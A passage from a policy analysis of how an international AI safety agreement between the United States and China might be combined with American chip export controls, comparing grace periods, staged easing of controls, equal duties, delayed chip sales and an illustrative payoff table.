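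In September, China's Foreign Ministry rejected calls from American AI companies to slow down, and warned against spreading panic. Chinese experts expressed similar views at a forum in Hong Kong. Gao Wen, who sits on a national advisory committee on AI strategy, said "development is paramount". He would restrict only systems that might exceed the limits of their design or rewrite their own goals, a limit that American safety researchers would recognise.

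Beijing's immediate aim on chips may be modest. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, says that China "needs to stop this spiral of additional export controls", according to NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*. If she is right, an American promise to add no further controls might matter more to Beijing than another batch of H200s, which it has been reluctant to let in.

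Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants both slower AI development and chip controls. In September he called for the industry to pace frontier AI deliberately, and he has since proposed a legal speed limit on AI systems that build their own successors. He argued in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025) that the controls could keep China from getting the millions of chips it would need to match the United States. The two positions are consistent, because a country with a secure lead can afford to slow down. But Chinese officials can object that both countries would slow down and the United States would stay ahead. Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese AI strategy institute, said in Hong Kong that evidence and market forces should set the pace, not powerful people with vested interests.

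Nvidia has argued that sales to China keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology. It also opposes giving anyone a way to turn off its chips remotely, as it said in its blog post *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware.* (2025). The company lost its best-known advocate of these sales when Jensen Huang resigned as chief executive in November.

### What would China gain from joining?

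A small example with invented numbers shows how a grace period and eased controls affect China's decision. Suppose China gains 4 points a year from international inspection of American developers, loses 6 from accepting inspections itself, and gains 3 from easier access to American chips. The agreement lasts 20 years, and a grace period would spare China the 6-point loss for the first 10.

| Terms | Gain in each of years 0–9 | Gain in each of years 10–19 | Total |
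|---|---|---|---|
| Equal duties, controls stay | −2 | −2 | −40 |
| Grace period, controls stay | +4 | −2 | +20 |
| Equal duties, controls eased | +1 | +1 | +20 |
| Grace period, controls eased | +7 | +1 | +80 |

If the treaty set equal terms and the controls stayed in place, China would lose 2 points every year by signing, so it would stay out. Either a grace period or eased controls would raise its total to +20 and could persuade it to sign.

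The difference appears in year 10, when the grace period ends. If the controls are still in place, China loses 2 points in every remaining year and would do better to leave, even if the inspections in the United States then stopped too. If the United States has eased the controls, China gains a point every year and has a reason to stay. A grace period alone could therefore lead China to sign an agreement and then abandon it when its own duties began. Other governments could try to deter China from leaving, for instance with a trade ban like the ozone treaty's, but the United States already withholds its best chips and so has less left to threaten to withhold.

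Eased controls help only if the chips arrive. In this example, China gains nothing each year if it receives two-thirds or less of the promised benefit, since 4 − 6 + 3 × ⅔ = 0. The result also depends on how much China fears American AI. If China valued inspections in the United States at more than 6 points a year, it would join on equal terms.

### Five possible settlements

The table gives a rough judgement of five ways to combine an AI agreement with the chip controls. The reasons follow.

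| Settlement | Would China join? | Would the US accept it? | Can inspectors verify it? | Can the US reverse it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controls eased in steps | Probably, if it got something early | Not at present | Yes, at large declared sites | Future sales, but not chips already delivered |
| Controls left outside the treaty | For light duties | Yes | Yes, but China would fear what inspectors might pass on | Yes |
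| Equal duties, no grace period | Perhaps, if the threshold is high | Perhaps, if the threshold is high | More easily than the others | Yes |
| Delayed access to chips | Perhaps, but less so each year | Probably | Sales easily, use only with inspectors | Future sales, but not chips already delivered |
| Grace period for other developing countries only | As for equal duties | More readily than one for China | Yes, if foreign companies can't use it | It expires by itself |

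### Easing the controls in steps

Under this settlement, China would accept a duty, inspectors would confirm that it was complying, and BIS would then relax one control. The first step could require little of either side. China might declare its largest data centres, and the United States might promise to add no controls for a year. Next, China could admit inspectors in return for a higher limit on H200 sales. BIS would begin to consider Blackwell chips case by case only after a year or two of clean inspections. BIS could relax these controls by changing its licensing policy, as it did for the H200, and China could remain in Country Group D:5.

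Cullen O'Keefe, a lawyer who works on AI governance, published a related design in *Chips for Peace* (2024). Members would regulate their own frontier AI developers and share the benefits of safe AI with other countries. They would also use export controls on chips and cloud computing to stop non-members from undercutting them. The United States and its allies would lead it because they control most of the chip supply. China would face the controls as long as it stayed outside. Beijing could reasonably see little difference from its present position unless membership brought chips.

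*International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), by Robert Trager, Ben Harack, Anka Reuel and colleagues, would give more of the decision to an international body. It proposes an organisation that would certify whole jurisdictions, not individual companies. The International Civil Aviation Organization similarly audits how well states oversee their airlines. States would refuse to import goods made with AI from uncertified jurisdictions and could also refuse to export specialised chips to them.

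China could in principle earn a certificate whether or not Washington trusted it, whereas a country can leave D:5 only when the US government decides to remove it. But BIS could keep its presumption of denial for a certified China unless the treaty required sales to certified countries as well as barring sales to uncertified ones.

The United States seems unlikely to accept either version soon. Its latest rules tightened the controls, most of the pressure in Congress is to tighten them further, and Trump has talked about selling older chips without asking China for inspections in return. India got its nuclear waiver in a little over three years, but the United States wanted India as a partner.

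Inspectors could check much of China's compliance. A data centre with tens of thousands of chips uses a lot of electricity and is hard to hide from satellites. Inspectors would have more trouble finding a few thousand chips in an ordinary office building, or proving that a declared cluster had done only what its operator claimed.

The United States could stop future sales if China broke its promise, but it could not get the delivered chips back. At 40 per cent utilisation, 100,000 H200s can finish a training run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations in 29 days. BIS could limit the damage by releasing chips in small quarterly lots, so that a breach left China with only the chips delivered so far. A remote off switch would limit it further, but Nvidia opposes one. The Chinese authorities were already questioning the security of the H20, and would be unlikely to let their companies build an AI industry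 on chips that Washington could turn off.

### Leaving the controls outside the treaty

The parties could include a clause preserving each country's right to control exports. This would avoid a repeat of the long dispute over trade under the Chemical Weapons Convention. The clause would also protect China's controls on gallium, germanium and other minerals that American manufacturers need.

The United States would have little trouble accepting this, because the two governments already behave roughly this way. In November, Washington announced new chip limits the same week that Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen and discussed AI safety, among other matters. China protested the limits but went ahead with the meeting.

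China has therefore shown that it will discuss safety without getting chips. But it gives up little by talking about incidents, and it would give up more by accepting inspections. If the treaty combined this clause with a grace period, the result would be the second row of the invented example, and China might leave in year 10. Without a grace period, China would join only if it highly valued restraining American developers.

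Smuggled chips could also complicate verification, because inspectors counting chips in Chinese data centres will sometimes find them. If inspectors reported these chips to BIS, it could use the serial numbers to trace the sellers and cut off other customers. China would probably demand that inspectors keep this information to themselves, or that the United States forgive past smuggling. Members of Congress would dislike either promise, but without one China would have a strong reason to keep inspectors away from many of its best clusters.

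Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, said that the September agreements may already be close to the most that US-China relations will allow. If so, this settlement is about as much as anyone can expect for now, and its duties would have to be light.

### Equal duties from the start

The treaty could instead bind both countries on the same day. This would avoid American senators' complaint about Kyoto, that China had no obligations. Inspectors could use one rule book for both countries, and nobody would argue about when China's duties began.

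*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a 2025 draft by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is the strictest version of this approach. The United States and China would lead a coalition that banned training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> operations, a hundredth of the threshold in the AI Diffusion Rule. Members would also have to keep any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s under monitoring. The same limits would apply to American and Chinese developers.

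With a ceiling that low, the chip controls would hardly affect what China could train. The 758 H100s that a data centre can rent to Chinese companies without a licence could finish the largest permitted run in 39 days. Huawei's campus in Inner Mongolia could do it in about nine hours. China would still want American chips for running models, which takes a lot of computing power when millions of people use them, but it would not need extra time to catch up in training.

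Neither government is close to accepting such a ceiling. It would stop the work of every leading American developer, and Trump has said he opposes "any form of globalist regulation". Chinese officials who reject a slowdown would object too. The researchers acknowledge that the political will does not yet exist.

A milder version would require inspection and safety tests for training runs above 10<sup>26</sup> operations, without banning anything. The threshold would be the same for both countries, but DeepSeek's V4 was probably trained with far fewer operations than that, so at first most of the inspected runs would be American. China's duties would begin to matter as its companies built larger models, which the chip controls would delay. A common threshold would therefore give China something like a grace period without labeling it as one. In the invented example, China's burden would start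 near zero and rise, instead of being 6 points from the first year.

This may be the easiest way for an American president to win domestic support for leniency towards China. But developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computation, so a Chinese company might build a dangerous system while staying below 10<sup>26</sup>. The parties could lower the threshold over time, but each reduction would bring more Chinese developers under inspection, giving China a reason to block it.

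### Selling chips once they are no longer the best

In an interview with Fox News in the week of the Shenzhen summit, Trump suggested that the United States could let Nvidia sell Blackwell chips to China in two or three years, once they were no longer the most advanced. He did not present this as an offer or ask for anything in return. But a treaty could turn the idea into a rule that any American chip becomes available to China a fixed number of years after it first goes on sale.

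With the wait in Trump's remark, Blackwell chips would be sold in late 2028 or late 2029, four or five years after they began shipping around the end of 2024. By contrast, the H200 went from first shipments to case-by-case review in less than two years. If chips kept improving as fast as they did between the H100 and the B200, a B200 would have about a fifth of the newest chip's computing power in late 2028 and an eighth in late 2029.

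A long delay would make this settlement easy for Washington to accept. Washington already has a version of the policy for the H200, and Nvidia would earn money from chips that American customers no longer wanted. Customs officers and inspectors could check the sales easily, because everyone would know the release dates. But verifying what Chinese companies did with the chips would be as hard as under the first settlement.

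China has less reason to want old chips. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that Bessent complained of a "paucity of orders" for the H200 and said that China was trying to build up its own chip industry. His complaint is a little misleading, since the chip's unofficial price in China has tripled and Beijing has held up imports. But the Chinese government's preference matters more in a treaty than the companies' preference. If Huawei's output grew as fast as in Epoch AI's optimistic case, Blackwell chips released in late 2029 might be worth very little as an inducement. If the United States wanted inspections in return for old chips, it would do better to offer the chips soon.

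Governments could also link the two delays, so that China's duties for a given size of training run began when the chips for it became available. The ozone treaty similarly timed a trade ban to start on the day that developing countries froze their use of HCFCs. China could not then complain that it had duties but no technology, and the United States would not be selling powerful chips to developers who were not inspected. But Beijing could postpone its duties by refusing to buy the chips. It has already kept H200s waiting in Hong Kong, so the treaty would need a final date on which China's duties began whether or not it had bought them.

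### A grace period for other countries only

A grace period might make more sense for countries such as Kenya and Bangladesh than for China. These countries have no leading AI developers to hold back, and their governments would need time to hire inspectors and write laws. American export controls would seldom conflict with a grace period there, because buyers in about 100 developing countries need no licence for AI chips.

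The parties to the ozone treaty have already split developing countries into groups, with different Kigali timetables for HFCs. An AI treaty that did the same would need a test that excluded China from the grace period. A limit per head, like the one in the ozone treaty, would not work, because China has only about 1.3 H100-equivalents per thousand people in its own territory, and a much smaller country with one big data centre could easily have more. A limit on each country's total would work better. If a country qualified only while it had fewer than 50,000 H100-equivalents, for example, China would be excluded because it has 36 times that many in its territory.

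Most of the difficulty would come from foreign companies. An American or Chinese developer could move its training to a country that had not yet begun inspections, much as Chinese companies have rented chips in South-East Asia. The treaty would have to deny the grace period to companies with foreign parents, and to local data centres that trained models for foreign customers. BIS already considers both in its rules on renting chips, which governments could use as a model. The limit on a country's total would also help, since a country that built a very large data centre would lose its grace period.

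The United States would accept this more readily than special terms for China. Some senators would still object on principle, as they did over Kyoto, but they could not say the treaty favoured America's main rival. The exception would end automatically when the extra years ran out, and the countries would then have the same duties as everyone else.

China would have to accept equal duties and give up a privilege it has kept under every major environmental treaty. It has already said it will not seek new special treatment in trade talks, and it could present a similar promise on AI as generosity towards poorer countries. Its Foreign Ministry says that AI should benefit all of humanity, so China would find it awkward to block extra time for Kenya. None of this would give China a reason to accept inspections itself. That reason would have to come from limits on American developers or from the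 chips.
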